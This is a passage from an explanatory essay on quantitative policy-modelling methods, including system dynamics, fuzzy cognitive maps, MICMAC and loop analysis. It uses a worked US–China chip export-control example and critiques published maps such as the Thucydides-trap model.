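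Adding an outflow matters more. The calculation leaves out the fact that chips wear out or become obsolete. If a fifth of the installed stock goes out of use each year, with or without controls, the shortfall peaks at only 109 units, in year 4.8, and disappears after 10.3 years. This one plausible change in structure moves the break-even date by three years, because many of the chips that China failed to buy in the first years would have been out of use by then anyway.

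The equations also give implausible results over long runs. By year 30 the domestic programme would be adding 270 units a year and still growing, because the model doesn't account for running out of engineers, electricity or customers. Modellers look for such problems by entering extreme values. Martinez-Moyano gives the example of a milk production model, which should show no milk output when there are no cows.

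### The same signs, different behaviour

The three years before the domestic programme delivers anything are a delay, and a delay usually involves a stock. When Beijing spends money on chip factories, the stock is the factories still under construction, which take years to produce any chips. Information is also delayed, as officials in Washington act on estimates of Chinese capability that may be a year or two old.

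Delays can change a loop's whole pattern of behaviour. The denial loop, in which Washington tightens controls to hold Chinese capability down, shows this on its own. Suppose Chinese capability has been 10 points above the level Washington tolerates for some years, and Washington now starts to act. Each year it sets controls that remove half of the excess it sees. If it sees a shortfall instead, it loosens the controls, and capability recovers by half of that shortfall. Only the age of Washington's information varies in the table below.

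| Age of information | Year 0 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One year old | 10 | 0.0 | −2.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
| Two years old | 10 | 0.0 | −7.5 | −5.0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| Three years old | 10 | 0.0 | −10.0 | −12.5 | −5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |

With current information, capability settles smoothly at the tolerated level. With information a year old, it overshoots once and then nearly settles. At two years it swings for a long time, but the swings shrink. At three years they grow. Because its information is out of date, Washington keeps tightening after capability has fallen far enough, and later keeps loosening for too long. All four rows have the same three arrows and signs, but a balancing loop that acts late enough can make a system less stable.

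The shape of a link also affects whether growth continues. In the catch-up loop, suppose that each round of tightening makes controls 1.5 times as severe. If the link from threat to controls is a straight line, controls that start at 10 points reach 577 after ten rounds. But if 100 points stands for a complete embargo, Washington cannot go further, and the controls level off in the sixth round. The link is still a plus, but it is now a curve that flattens at 100 points.

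Simulation can also show that policies that sound equally sensible have opposite effects. Martinez-Moyano describes a model of the jail system in Cook County, Illinois, with 3,200 people in it. A 20 per cent increase in the capacity to release inmates on bond raised that number to 3,783, while a 20 per cent increase in support for people after their release lowered it to 2,318. In the model, overloaded support services made released people more likely to return to jail. The data were notional, so these are not estimates for Cook County, but few readers of the diagram would have guessed that the first policy would increase the number of people in the system.

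### Can people do this in their heads?

Simulation is useful because people often can't work out from a diagram how its stocks will behave. Linda Booth Sweeney and John Sterman tested this ability by giving MIT graduate students a picture of a bathtub and a graph of the water flowing in and out, and asking them to sketch the amount of water in the tub over time. The outflow was constant, the inflow rose and fell in a regular pattern, and there was no feedback or delay. Sterman reports that only 36 per cent got it right, even with generous marking. Many drew a water level that copied the shape of the inflow.

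To test whether the students simply couldn't read graphs, Sterman designed a task with a graph of the people entering and leaving a department store each minute for half an hour. Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, gave it to 173 students on an MIT course, all of whom had taken calculus. Of these, 96 per cent correctly identified the minute when the most people entered, and 95 per cent the minute when the most people left. But only 44 per cent could say when the most people were *in* the store, and only 31 per cent when the fewest were. The store is fullest when the two lines cross, because until then more people are entering than leaving. When asked when the store was fullest, 29 per cent chose the minute when entries exceeded exits by the most, and 17 per cent thought the graph didn't contain the answer.

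Cronin and colleagues call this mistake of assuming that a stock has the same shape as its flows the *correlation heuristic*. In the chip example, people who make it would expect the shortfall to be worst in the first three years, when the annual gap is largest, and to be over in year 7, when it is actually at its peak.

The researchers then tried to reduce the error. They cut the data from 30 minutes to 12 and presented them as lines, bars, a table or plain text. People shown bars did best, with 69 per cent correctly identifying when the store was fullest, but the differences between lines and bars were not statistically significant. In another experiment, undergraduates could leave a one-hour session as soon as they had answered everything correctly, but they did no better on their first attempt than others. Only 16 per cent identified the minute when the store was fullest. They were told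 which answers were wrong, but still needed an average of 4.6 attempts to get both stock questions right, and some never did.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. Cronin and colleagues also replaced the store with a bathtub or with two cars and found no significant improvement, but each version had only 13 to 18 participants, so they could have missed a fairly large benefit. Newell, Kary and colleagues, however, found in *Managing our Debt* that a change of context reduced the use of the correlation heuristic by 44 per cent in a problem about global warming. The difficulty of the pattern also matters. MIT students averaged 83 per cent on the simplest of the original bathtub tasks.

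Training helps too. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman asked 167 students near the end of a half-term course to draw the number of people in the store. The share of wrong answers was 25 per cent, against 46 per cent for the previous year's class, which had done the same task on its first day. For the hardest patterns, in which the inflow followed a curve, it was 41 per cent against 64. The two groups were alike in age and background, but Sterman did not assign students to them at random. Participants in a policy workshop won't have taken the course, and they will be looking at several stocks connected by loops.

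The puzzle experiments are good evidence that people misjudge how a diagram's stocks will behave, but weaker evidence that seeing a simulation improves policy decisions.

### Putting numbers on soft variables

Analysts can count chips, but they cannot directly measure how threatened Washington feels or how determined Beijing is to become independent, and both affect the outcome. An analyst who assigns determination a value of 7 has made the number up, yet the date a simulation produces from it looks as exact as one based on shipping records. Some modellers therefore include only what they can measure, because they doubt that anyone could test an estimate of a quantity without data.

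Sterman answers by citing Forrester's 1961 remark that leaving a variable out is equivalent to giving it an effect of zero, "probably the only value that is known to be wrong". Suppose that in the chip calculation the growth of the domestic programme depends on Beijing's determination, and an analyst leaves the programme out because determination can't be measured. The shortfall then keeps rising by 40 units a year and reaches 400 in year 10, compared with 155 in the full calculation. The simplified calculation also can't show the controls backfiring.

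Still, a value that is certainly wrong may be closer to the truth than a bad guess. If the programme's annual output really grows by only 2 units each year, the true shortfall in year 10 is 351. Omitting the programme gives a shortfall of 400, while guessing growth of 20 units gives a surplus of 90. Forrester's remark is a good reason to include a variable, but it doesn't make any particular number credible.

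It also doesn't apply to an analyst who keeps the soft variable in the diagram but declines to simulate, since that analyst has not set anything to zero. Sterman's answer to this analyst is that people who look at a diagram will draw conclusions about how it behaves, so they will be simulating it in their heads, and the experiments show that they do this badly. He grants that mapping without numbers can be very valuable to officials, and that data for a formal model are seldom cheap. But he calls it "sloppy and lazy" for modellers to say that they only want insight and so needn't compare their model with the numerical data that exist.

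The practical compromise is to run the model over a range of guesses and report only the conclusions that hold across the whole range. Here is the chip calculation with three speeds for the domestic programme.

| Yearly growth in domestic supply (units a year) | Annual gap closes | Peak shortfall (units) | Shortfall repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Year 11 | 280 | Year 21.6 |
| 10 | Year 7 | 200 | Year 13.3 |
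| 20 | Year 5 | 160 | Year 9 |

In every row, the shortfall grows, peaks and then slowly shrinks, and it is not made up until long after annual supply has recovered. The date when it is made up varies by more than twelve years, so an analyst who knows only that growth is between 5 and 20 should report a range of about 9 to 22 years, without decimals. Even that range assumes the model's structure is right. Sterman warns that results usually depend far more on a model's boundary, level of detail and representation of decisions than on its parameter values, and that modellers rarely test for this. In the chip example, such tests would include letting old chips wear out, as above, and letting Washington respond to the domestic programme by also restricting the machines that Chinese factories need.

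## How a weighted influence graph calculates an outcome

A weighted influence graph needs much less information than a simulation of stocks and flows. Once the links have weights, the analyst only has to choose a rule for passing changes along them and can then calculate the outcome in a spreadsheet. Several rules are in use, and the choice of rule can determine whether export controls appear to work or backfire.

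### The weight matrix

The *weight matrix* is the graph written as a table, with a row for each cause and a column for each effect. The entry in row *i* and column *j*, written *w<sub>ij</sub>*, is the weight of the link from node *i* to node *j*, or zero if there is no link. Here is the export-control example with new, invented weights.

| From ↓ to → | Controls | Investment | Capability | Threat |
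|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 0 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Investment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Capability | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Threat | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each node's row lists the nodes it acts on, and its column lists the nodes that act on it. Capability is the only node with two entries in its column, because the catch-up path and the denial path meet there. Experts usually supply the weights, and a modest change in one weight can reverse the sign of the result.

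### The pulse process

The simplest rule follows a single change, or pulse, as it spreads. Roberts (1971), in *Signed digraphs and the growing demand for energy*, developed it at RAND to study questions such as whether a new power plant draws in factories that then need more power. At each step, every change travels one link further and is multiplied by the weight of that link:

change in *j* at step *t* + 1 = Σ<sub>i</sub> (change in *i* at step *t*) × *w<sub>ij</sub>*

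The Σ adds the changes arriving from several nodes. A node's value is its starting value plus all its changes so far. The table shows what happens when Washington tightens the controls by 1 point at step 0.

| Step | Controls | Investment | Capability | Threat | Capability, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.60 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.40 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
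| 3 | −0.22 | 0 | 0 | +0.24 | −0.10 |
| 4 | +0.17 | −0.13 | +0.09 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.13 | +0.07 | −0.14 |
| 6 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 | −0.11 | −0.09 |

Capability falls by 0.4 in the first step, when the denial of chips takes effect, and rises by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 in the second, when the extra investment takes effect. Later changes come from feedback through threat and controls. They shrink, and capability ends up about 0.09 points below where it started. With these weights the controls lower capability, though the extra investment offsets three-quarters of their initial effect in the second step.

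The rule sets no limit on how large the changes can become. If all five links had full-strength weights of 1 or −1, the changes would swing up and down and, in the long run, grow by about 22 per cent a step. At step 12, the original one-point tightening would raise capability by 6 points in that step alone.

Roberts also saw that a fixed weight is an approximation. In a growing city, a moderate rise in population creates pressure to modernise, but a large one can strain the budget so much that modernisation stops. One number can't represent a link that changes sign, so the weights are valid at best over a limited range.

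Analysts also apply the same multiplication to the values of the nodes instead of the changes. *The potential of Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for semi-quantitative scenario development* (Kok, 2009) does this for deforestation in the Brazilian Amazon. According to Kok, the values can shrink to zero, grow without end, settle into a cycle or stabilise at constant levels, and the pattern usually becomes clear within 20 to 30 rounds. The values have no units and are meaningful only relative to one another, so a result can show that one driver ends up higher than another but not by how many hectares.

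Kok suggests calibrating such a map by adjusting its weights until the values stabilise, assuming that the real system is at or near equilibrium. For an arms race, this would assume stability when the map was supposed to be used to find out whether the race stabilises.

### Matrix powers and MICMAC

The pulse process amounts to multiplying repeatedly by the weight matrix, *W*. Each entry in *W*² adds up the effects along all paths of exactly two links. The entry from controls to capability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same number as in the second step above. Entries in *W*³ do the same for three-link paths, and so on.

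MICMAC, a French method of *structural analysis*, uses matrix powers to rank variables by their indirect influence. Arcade, Godet and colleagues, in *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, trace it to a 1974 study of nuclear energy in France. A working group lists up to about 80 variables and asks, for each ordered pair, whether the first directly influences the second. For 70 variables, this means almost 5,000 questions. The group grades each influence as weak (1), average (2) or strong (3), but doesn't record whether it is positive or negative. The grades are entered in a matrix *M*, where the sum of a variable's row measures its direct influence and the sum of its column measures its dependence on the others. To include indirect influence, the analyst ranks the variables by the row sums of *M*², *M*³ and so on until the ranking stops changing.

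Suppose that the links in the export-control example from controls to investment, from capability to threat and from threat to controls are strong, and that the other two are average. The row sums are then:

| Length of paths | Controls | Investment | Capability | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 links | 12 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| 3 links | 36 | 18 | 45 | 36 |
| 4 links | 144 | 90 | 108 | 108 |

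Controls rank first for direct influence, threat for paths of two links and capability for paths of three. The order settles only at the eleventh power of the matrix, with controls first, then threat, capability and investment, so an analyst who stopped early could have put any of the first three at the top. Such a small graph is an extreme case, and a matrix with dozens of variables normally settles much sooner.

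Because the grades have no signs, the catch-up and denial paths add up instead of offsetting each other. So MICMAC can rank controls as the most influential node without showing whether they raise or lower Chinese capability. The ranking may be enough for choosing which variables to study, which is the method's stated purpose, but it can't help anyone choose a policy.

The method also handles feedback awkwardly. Arcade and colleagues advise groups to avoid recording direct influences in both directions between two variables, and to keep the more direct one if possible. To draw the variables as a hierarchy, the analyst replaces each set of variables connected by loops with a single "macro variable". Loops connect all four nodes of the export-control example, so the whole graph would become one macro variable. Arcade and colleagues acknowledge that the hierarchy is no longer of interest in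 such cases.

### The fuzzy cognitive map

A fuzzy cognitive map prevents the numbers from growing without limit by passing each node's total input through a squashing function, also called an activation function:

*a<sub>j</sub>*(*t* + 1) = *f*( Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) × *w<sub>ij</sub>* )

Here *a<sub>j</sub>*(*t*) is the value of node *j* at step *t*, and *f* is the squashing function. Three choices of *f* are common. A *hard threshold* gives 1 if the input is above zero and 0 otherwise, so each node is either on or off. The *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e<sup>−λx</sup>), is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and λ sets how steep it is. The *hyperbolic tangent* has a similar shape but runs from −1 to 1.

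At each step, the rule replaces every node's value instead of adding a change to it. A node with no incoming links therefore loses its starting value after one step, unless the analyst links it to itself. Some versions let every node keep part of its old value. *Soft computing for crisis management and political decision making* (Andreou, Mateou and Zombanakis, 2004) uses such a version in a map of the Cyprus conflict.

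A run can end in three ways. At a *fixed point*, the values stop changing. In a *limit cycle*, the same sequence of values repeats forever. In *chaos*, no pattern repeats. A map with on-off nodes can't be chaotic, because it has a finite number of states (16 for four nodes) and must eventually return to a state it has already been in, after which it repeats itself.

An analyst can also test a what-if question on the map in two ways, which *Agentic Chunking and Bayesian De-chunking of AI Generated Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Panda, Adigun and Kosko, 2026) calls *pulsing* and *clamping*. Pulsing a node sets its value for one step, to represent a one-off event. Clamping it holds the value fixed throughout the run, to represent a policy that stays in force whatever happens.

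The next table shows the results with US controls clamped at 0 and then at 1, using the same five weights each time. The first row is calculated without a squashing function.

| Function | Capability with controls at 0 | Capability with controls at 1 | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.10 | Controls work |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 0 | −0.13 | Controls work |
| Sigmoid (λ = 1) | 0.56 | 0.48 | Controls work |
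| Hard threshold | 0 | 1 | Controls backfire |

The hard threshold reverses the result by rounding small positive inputs up to 1. Controls at 1 give investment an input of 0.6, which the function turns into 1. Capability then receives 0.5 from investment and −0.4 from the controls, and the function turns the difference of 0.1 into 1. Under the same function, a pulse of controls switches on investment, then capability, then threat and then the controls again, in a four-step cycle that repeats forever. The denial of chips has no effect on this cycle, because capability is already at zero when the denial arrives and cannot fall further.

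### Results that come from the function

*A revised cognitive mapping methodology for modeling and simulation* (Nápoles, Grau and Salgueiro, 2024) uses a map of predators, prey and grass to show that the choice of activation function can change the outcome. In the map, prey increase predators, grass increases prey, and predators reduce prey. All three nodes started at 0.5, and the map ran for 20 steps. The values settled at a fixed point with the sigmoid function but kept rising and falling with the hyperbolic tangent.

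The sigmoid version gives a stable answer, which an analyst might prefer, but it has only one fixed point, so the map ends in the same state whatever the starting values. The cycling version is closer to how predators and prey behave in nature.

The export-control example has the same problem. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* (2026) describes a theorem that a sigmoid map has exactly one fixed point if the square root of the sum of its squared weights is less than 4/λ. For the five weights used here, that square root is 1.38. With the usual λ of 1, the limit is 4 because the sigmoid's slope is never more than ¼. If one run starts with severe controls and another with none, each step reduces the difference between them to at most 1.38/4, or about a third, of its previous size, so almost nothing is left of it after ten steps. Both runs end with capability at 0.51.

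The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and many maps that don't meet it behave in the same way. The review reports a test of 10,000 random maps with 2 to 20 nodes, each run from 100 starting points. With λ at 1, the default setting in the field, every map had a unique fixed point, including dense ones whose weights were far over the limit. A published map of European freshwater resources, with 17 links, had one too. The review concludes that maps with a unique fixed point are useless for any simulation or prediction.

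That criticism goes too far because it overlooks clamping. Holding a node fixed changes the system as well as its starting point, which is why the sigmoid map in the table above gave a capability of 0.56 without controls and 0.48 with them. The criticism applies fully to scenarios that differ only in their starting values, so readers of a published map should check whether its scenarios clamp nodes or only change where they start.

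The sigmoid also turns an input of zero into 0.5. In the run with controls clamped at 0, nothing acts on investment, but its value is still 0.5. That value adds 0.25 to the input of capability, although investment in this example is meant to be a response to the controls. Nápoles and colleagues warn that a node with zero input can suddenly become active and pass its value on to others.

At the other end of the curve, a function becomes *saturated* when large differences in input make almost no difference to the output. If four influences of 1 act on a node, the hyperbolic tangent gives it a value of 0.999. Removing two of them lowers the value only to 0.964, a drop of less than 4 per cent. A saturated map may therefore look robust only because its output barely responds to changes. To measure this effect, Nápoles and colleagues started with a map in which every node suppressed every other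 at full strength, and then reversed the weights one by one. With the hyperbolic tangent, the final state left saturation only after about 15 reversals.

Steps cause a different problem, also in the pulse process. A step usually has no stated length, and every link takes exactly one step. In the export-control example, the gain in capability arrives one step after the loss because the path through investment has one more link. No single step length fits both links, because a one-month step would mean that the Chinese chip industry catches up in two months, while a three-year step would mean that customs officers take three years to stop a shipment. Kok dealt with this by including only factors that work on a short and similar timescale, which meant leaving out slow ones such as soil degradation. Doing the same for export controls would mean leaving out the chip factories.

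### Repairs

One proposed solution is to raise λ, which makes the sigmoid steeper. *A Review on Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping* describes tests in which this allowed some maps to end in different states, but many small or sparse maps still had a unique fixed point. The steeper curve also pushed values towards 0 and 1, which brought back the rounding of the hard threshold.

The review prefers the *quasi-nonlinear* rule, which mixes each node's starting value into every step:

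*a<sub>j</sub>*(*t* + 1) = φ × *f*( Σ<sub>i</sub> *a<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) × *w<sub>ij</sub>* ) + (1 − φ) × *a<sub>j</sub>*(0)

The coefficient φ lies between 0 and 1. When it is below 1, two different starting points can never lead to the same fixed point. At a fixed point, *a<sub>j</sub>* no longer changes, so the equation can be solved for *a<sub>j</sub>*(0) and has only one solution. This guarantees that different scenarios end differently, but partly because the calculation carries the starting values into the result. If φ is 0.5, half of every node's starting value is still present at the end, even if the node has no effect on anything else. A difference between two results is therefore no longer evidence that the links produced it.

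Nápoles and colleagues propose a more thorough revision, which they call *neural cognitive mapping*. Node values represent changes, as in the pulse process, and a second equation converts these into amounts, such as the number of predators. The experts have to specify how long a step lasts. A new squashing function divides a node's input by the sum of the absolute weights of its incoming links, raises the size of the result to a power β and restores the sign. This keeps values between −1 and 1 without flattening the ends of the curve.

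The review recommends this method as an alternative and says it gives a meaningful interpretation even of unique fixed points. The review comes partly from Tilburg and Eindhoven, the universities where the method was developed. But experts have to choose β, and their choice can again determine the outcome. In a map of crime and punishment, a β of 0.8 produced cycles, while 1.0 and 1.2 led to a fixed point at zero.

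In the export-control example, the division has the odd effect of cancelling out three of the five weights. If a node has only one incoming link, its input is the cause multiplied by the weight, and the function divides this by the same weight. Investment, threat and controls each have one incoming link, so the weights on those links no longer affect how changes spread. A one-point tightening now raises investment by a full point, whether the weight on that link is 0.6 or 0.1. With β at 1, capability falls by 0.44 in the first step and rises by 0.56 in the second, so the repaired rule gives a net gain over the two steps, whereas the original weights gave a net loss.

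### A published map: the Thucydides trap

The map of the United States and China that Osoba and Kosko built from Graham Allison's account has 17 nodes. Fear, a sense of entitlement or honour, and a clash of national interests come from Thucydides. The others are each country's military posture, public resentment and economic dominance, along with geographical distance, diplomacy, nuclear weapons, shared culture, economic interdependence, friction from alliances, historical military momentum and war. Osoba and Kosko estimated the weights from Allison's text. Fear, entitlement and clashing interests each add 0.3 to war, while distance and nuclear weapons each subtract 0.2 and shared culture subtracts 0.1.

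The researchers tried every combination of clamped inputs, and 19.3 per cent ended in lasting peace. Those combinations typically had great distance, nuclear deterrence, a shared culture, economic interdependence and open diplomatic channels. As a check, the researchers replaced every weight with 1 or −1, and the share ending in lasting peace fell to 14.7 per cent. They count this as evidence that the result doesn't depend much on the exact weights.

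The map's structure helps explain why. The printed weight matrix contains 24 links and five loops. Fear forms a loop with each country's military posture, entitlement forms one with each country's public resentment, and war has a link to itself. All five loops are reinforcing. None of the nodes that favour peace has an incoming link, so a war scare cannot lead to more diplomacy, and damage from a confrontation cannot make either side more cautious. A map whose only feedback is escalation will mostly produce war. Changing the size of the weights does not add or remove links, so the check could not have revealed a missing balancing loop.

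In one run, the United States had a strong military posture and a resentful public, and China was economically dominant. The two countries were economically interdependent, had good diplomatic channels and could deter each other with nuclear weapons. The map reached a fixed point in four steps, with war switched on. Osoba and Kosko report that war persisted when they changed diplomacy or distance, but switching on shared culture prevented it.

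This last result is hard to reproduce from the printed weights. In this run, fear, entitlement and clashing interests together add 0.9 to war, while nuclear weapons subtract 0.2 and shared culture subtracts 0.1, leaving 0.6. Osoba and Kosko give a threshold of zero for on-off nodes, so war should stay on. Their run apparently used a different threshold or some other setting, and the finding that shared culture prevents war depends on it.

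In the 2026 follow-up, Panda and colleagues used a language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to draw maps from three overlapping parts of an article by Allison, one map from each part. They then calculated five more maps from these, three with an operation modelled on Bayes' theorem and two as mixtures. When they clamped on the node for the rising power's ambition and entitlement, seven of the eight maps ended in war. The exception was the map drawn from the second half of the article. The eight results are not independent, because five of the maps were calculated from the other three, and all of them come from a single article warning that such rivalries can lead to war.

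The follow-up also shows that the way a text is split can affect whether the resulting map contains feedback. Panda and colleagues list the number of nonzero eigenvalues of each weight matrix. If there are none, a pulse dies out completely within a limited number of steps, which normally means that the graph has no loops. There were none when Gemini read the whole article at once or in three overlapping parts. When the researchers cut the article into eight separate parts, the combined map had seven nonzero eigenvalues and six possible endings. With sixteen parts, it had two endings.

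## What an edge weight means and how much depends on it

In the weight matrix for the export-control example, the link from US controls to Chinese chip investment has a weight of 0.6. The matrix gives no unit, and an expert who supplies that number could mean at least five different things by it. The table shows what each meaning would imply if the next link, from investment to capability, had a weight of 0.5 in the same sense.

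| Meaning | What 0.6 states | Along the path (0.6, then 0.5) | Where two causes meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | Controls that are 1 per cent stricter raise investment by 0.6 per cent | Capability rises by 0.3 per cent | Small effects add up |
| Probability | Tighter controls have a 60 per cent chance of triggering an investment programme | 30 per cent, if the second chance is the same whatever triggered the programme | Independent chances of 60 and 50 per cent make 80 per cent, not 110 |
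| Correlation | Controls and investment have tended to rise together | Anything from −0.39 to 0.99 | Depends on how the causes correlate with each other |
| Share of influence | Controls account for 60 per cent of the rise in investment | 30 per cent of the rise in capability, if all investment is equally productive | The shares of all causes add up to 100 per cent |
| Confidence | The expert is 60 per cent sure that the link exists | 30 per cent sure that both links exist, if the two doubts are unrelated | Gives no size to add |

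Influence graphs multiply weights along a path and add the results where paths meet. This works only if the weights are elasticities, or gains, which measure change in points instead of per cent. A probability can't be negative, so it can't represent the denial of chips. Shares and confidence levels don't measure the size of an effect, since a share of 60 per cent may be 60 per cent of almost nothing, and an expert can be 95 per cent sure of a tiny effect.

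Mkhitaryan and Giabbanelli (2021), in *How Modeling Methods for Fuzzy Cognitive Mapping Can Benefit from Psychology Research*, describe the weights in fuzzy cognitive maps as strengths of causation, not rates or probabilities. This description still leaves the weights without a unit. If an analyst takes one weight of 0.6 from an economist's estimate of an elasticity and another of 0.5 from an official's estimate of a probability, their product, 0.3, is neither an elasticity nor a probability.

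Multiplying two weights can give the wrong indirect effect even when both weights are right. *Criterial Approach to Verification at Cognitive Mapping of Ill-Structured Situation Dynamics*, by Abramova and Kovriga, examines a map of the drug trade in a transit country. In the map, domestic demand raises imports for home use, which increase the trade's receipts. Higher receipts make the trade more attractive, and that raises imports for transit. Each link looks reasonable, but experts judged that domestic demand had no effect on transit shipments. The mistake comes from the broad node "receipts", which combines money from two separate markets. A node called "Chinese chip investment" could cause the same mistake. If controls mainly pushed money into older chips for cars, while AI capability depended on advanced ones, both links would be real, but controls would not affect capability through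 them.

Abramova and Kovriga also warn against counting an influence twice. In a published map of cocaine use, corruption raises profits directly and also by making drugs more available, although the direct link only summarises the indirect one. They also note that modellers add influences by default, even where multiplying them may make more sense. For example, a chip factory with money but no machines produces nothing, but adding the two influences would give it half its output.

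### From "strong" to a number

Many experts would rather call a link weak, medium or strong than choose a number. *Analyzing and Simplifying Model Uncertainty in Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Lavin and Giabbanelli, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which each term stands for a range of values without sharp boundaries and fuzzy logic turns the experts' answers into one number per link. But the terms only rank links by strength, so somebody has to choose the ranges.

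The choice of numbers for weak, medium and strong can decide the result. Suppose experts call both links on the catch-up path strong and the denial link medium. If weak, medium and strong stand for 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the net effect of controls on capability is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 = −0.04, so the controls reduce capability. If they stand for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the net effect is 0.75 × 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.06, so the controls increase it. Both scales are evenly spaced and keep the experts' order.

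Weights that experts give one link at a time may also be incompatible, because the experts may assume different units. For example, an expert on Chinese industrial policy might treat a point of investment as $1 billion and say that a point of controls adds 0.6 points. A chip engineer might treat a point of investment as $10 billion and say that each point adds 0.5 points of capability. Both are right on their own scales, but multiplying their weights gives 0.3 points for the path, which is ten times too high. The first expert's 0.6 points are only 0.06 points on the engineer's scale, so the path is worth 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03 points. The same problem arises if one expert is thinking about next year and the other about the next decade. The analyst therefore has to fix a unit and a period for every node before asking about any link, which is impossible if the nodes are vague. Abramova and Kovriga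 point out that the cocaine map has nodes called "cartels" and "street gangs", without making clear what about them is supposed to increase.

### How one weight reverses the conclusion

With the weights in the matrix, one extra point of controls changes Chinese capability by 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.10 in the first round. An analyst who thinks investment turns into capability a little more efficiently might set that weight at 0.7 instead of 0.5, which gives 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.02. A disagreement of 0.2 about one of the five links therefore reverses the policy conclusion. The sign changes at a weight of about 0.67, and nobody can estimate such a weight to within a few hundredths.

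In later rounds, the feedback through threat and controls slightly shrinks the effect for the first analyst and slightly enlarges it for the second, but doesn't change its sign for either. The sensible way to read both results is that the two paths roughly cancel out. A report that gives only the direction of the effect, or colours the node red or green, leaves this out.

Ecologists have studied this problem more than anyone else, because a food web is also an influence graph, with link signs that are obvious and strengths that are hard to measure. In *Exact probabilities for the indeterminacy of complex networks*, Koslicki and Novak (2017) calculated how four species respond to a lasting change in any one of them. Reducing one weight from 0.045 to 0.005, which removed most of the link, reversed two of the 16 predicted responses. When they deleted the links between the second and fourth species,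 leaving a plain food chain, no error in the size of a weight could reverse any response.

### What averaging conceals

There are few published measurements of how much experts differ. Lavin and Giabbanelli report that in a map of the causes of obesity, the experts' assessments varied significantly on a third of the links. The standard response is to average the weights, which can produce a conclusion that no expert holds. In this invented case, two experts agree that denial lowers capability by 0.4 points but disagree about the catch-up path.

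| | Controls → investment | Investment → capability | Net effect on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.41 |
| Expert B | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.37 |
| Average weights | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.10 |

Expert A thinks the controls backfire badly, and expert B thinks they work well. Averaging their weights produces a map that shows a mild success, while averaging their conclusions instead gives +0.02, a slight failure. The results differ because A's high weights multiply each other, an effect the averaged map can't reproduce.

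Some procedures count the estimates of more credible experts more heavily, for example by asking participants to rate one another. Schuerkamp and colleagues found that only two of eight alternatives to the ordinary average had ever been tested to see how their results differed from the average's. Weighting by credibility would help if A or B were simply the better judge, but it would still merge two opposed theories into one number.

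Another approach is to keep a range of weights for each link. Analysts then often run the map with the midpoint of each range. Lavin and Giabbanelli object that this discards the disagreement the ranges were meant to preserve.

Data can narrow the ranges of the weights without determining their exact values. Algorithms can adjust a map's weights until it reproduces observations, but Mkhitaryan and Giabbanelli stress that many sets of weights can fit equally well. They show two adjustments of the same map that match the same data, one with large changes to a few links and the other with smaller changes to many. In the export-control example, data on controls and capability alone could not distinguish 0.6 × 0.5 from 0.75 × 0.4, although the first pair implies a more efficient chip industry.

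### Loop analysis

Loop analysis avoids the problem by identifying which conclusions hold for every set of weights with the given signs. The American ecologist Richard Levins developed it in the 1970s. *On the History of Ecosystem Dynamical Modeling* traces the technique to economics in the 1920s, and researchers have since applied it to social questions, as in *The web of conflict-related interactions in Colombia*. The philosopher James Justus explains its appeal in *Qualitative Scientific Modeling and Loop Analysis* (2005). Measuring every interaction among *n* species would take numerous experiments for each of *n*² quantities, but we know without experiments that a predator harms its prey.

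The analyst imagines a lasting push on one node and works out whether each node ends up higher or lower once the system settles. According to *Application of loop analysis for the qualitative assessment of surveillance and control*, this assumes that the system stays close to equilibrium and that no link changes sign. If we also assume that each node in the export-control example drifts back towards its normal level when nothing acts on it, the signs give these results.

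| Lasting push on ↓ | Controls | Investment | Capability | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US controls | + | + | ? | ? |
| Chinese chip investment | + | + | + | + |
| Chinese AI capability | + | + | + | + |
| Threat perceived in Washington | + | + | ? | + |

Thirteen of the 16 responses have the same sign for all weights. For example, if Beijing puts more money into chips for reasons of its own, Chinese capability ends up higher however strongly Washington reacts. The signs of the other three depend on the weights, and these include the one the analyst wanted to know. For these, loop analysis gives a condition instead of a sign. Tighter controls raise capability if *ab* is larger than *d*, which is the inequality from the first section.

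In larger graphs such conditions can run to hundreds of terms, so Dambacher, Li and Rossignol (2003), in *Qualitative predictions in model ecosystems*, count the positive and negative terms instead. Each response is a sum of terms, one for each combination of a path from the pushed node to the responding node with loops among the nodes not on that path. The response's score is the absolute difference between the numbers of positive and negative terms, divided by the total number of terms. A score of 1 means that all the terms have the same sign, and 0 means that they are evenly split. The effect of US controls on Chinese capability has one positive and one negative term, so it scores 0. In a plankton community with five variables, eight of the 25 responses scored 1 and five scored 0.

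Dambacher and colleagues tested how reliable the intermediate scores are by giving each of 18 signed graphs, with five or ten nodes, 5,000 sets of random weights between 0.01 and 1. When the score was above 0.5, meaning that more than three-quarters of the terms had the same sign, the predicted sign was generally right in over 90 per cent of cases. Accuracy fell quickly below that score. The counts were a poor guide to which nodes respond most, because weak links and uneven weights easily changed the order.

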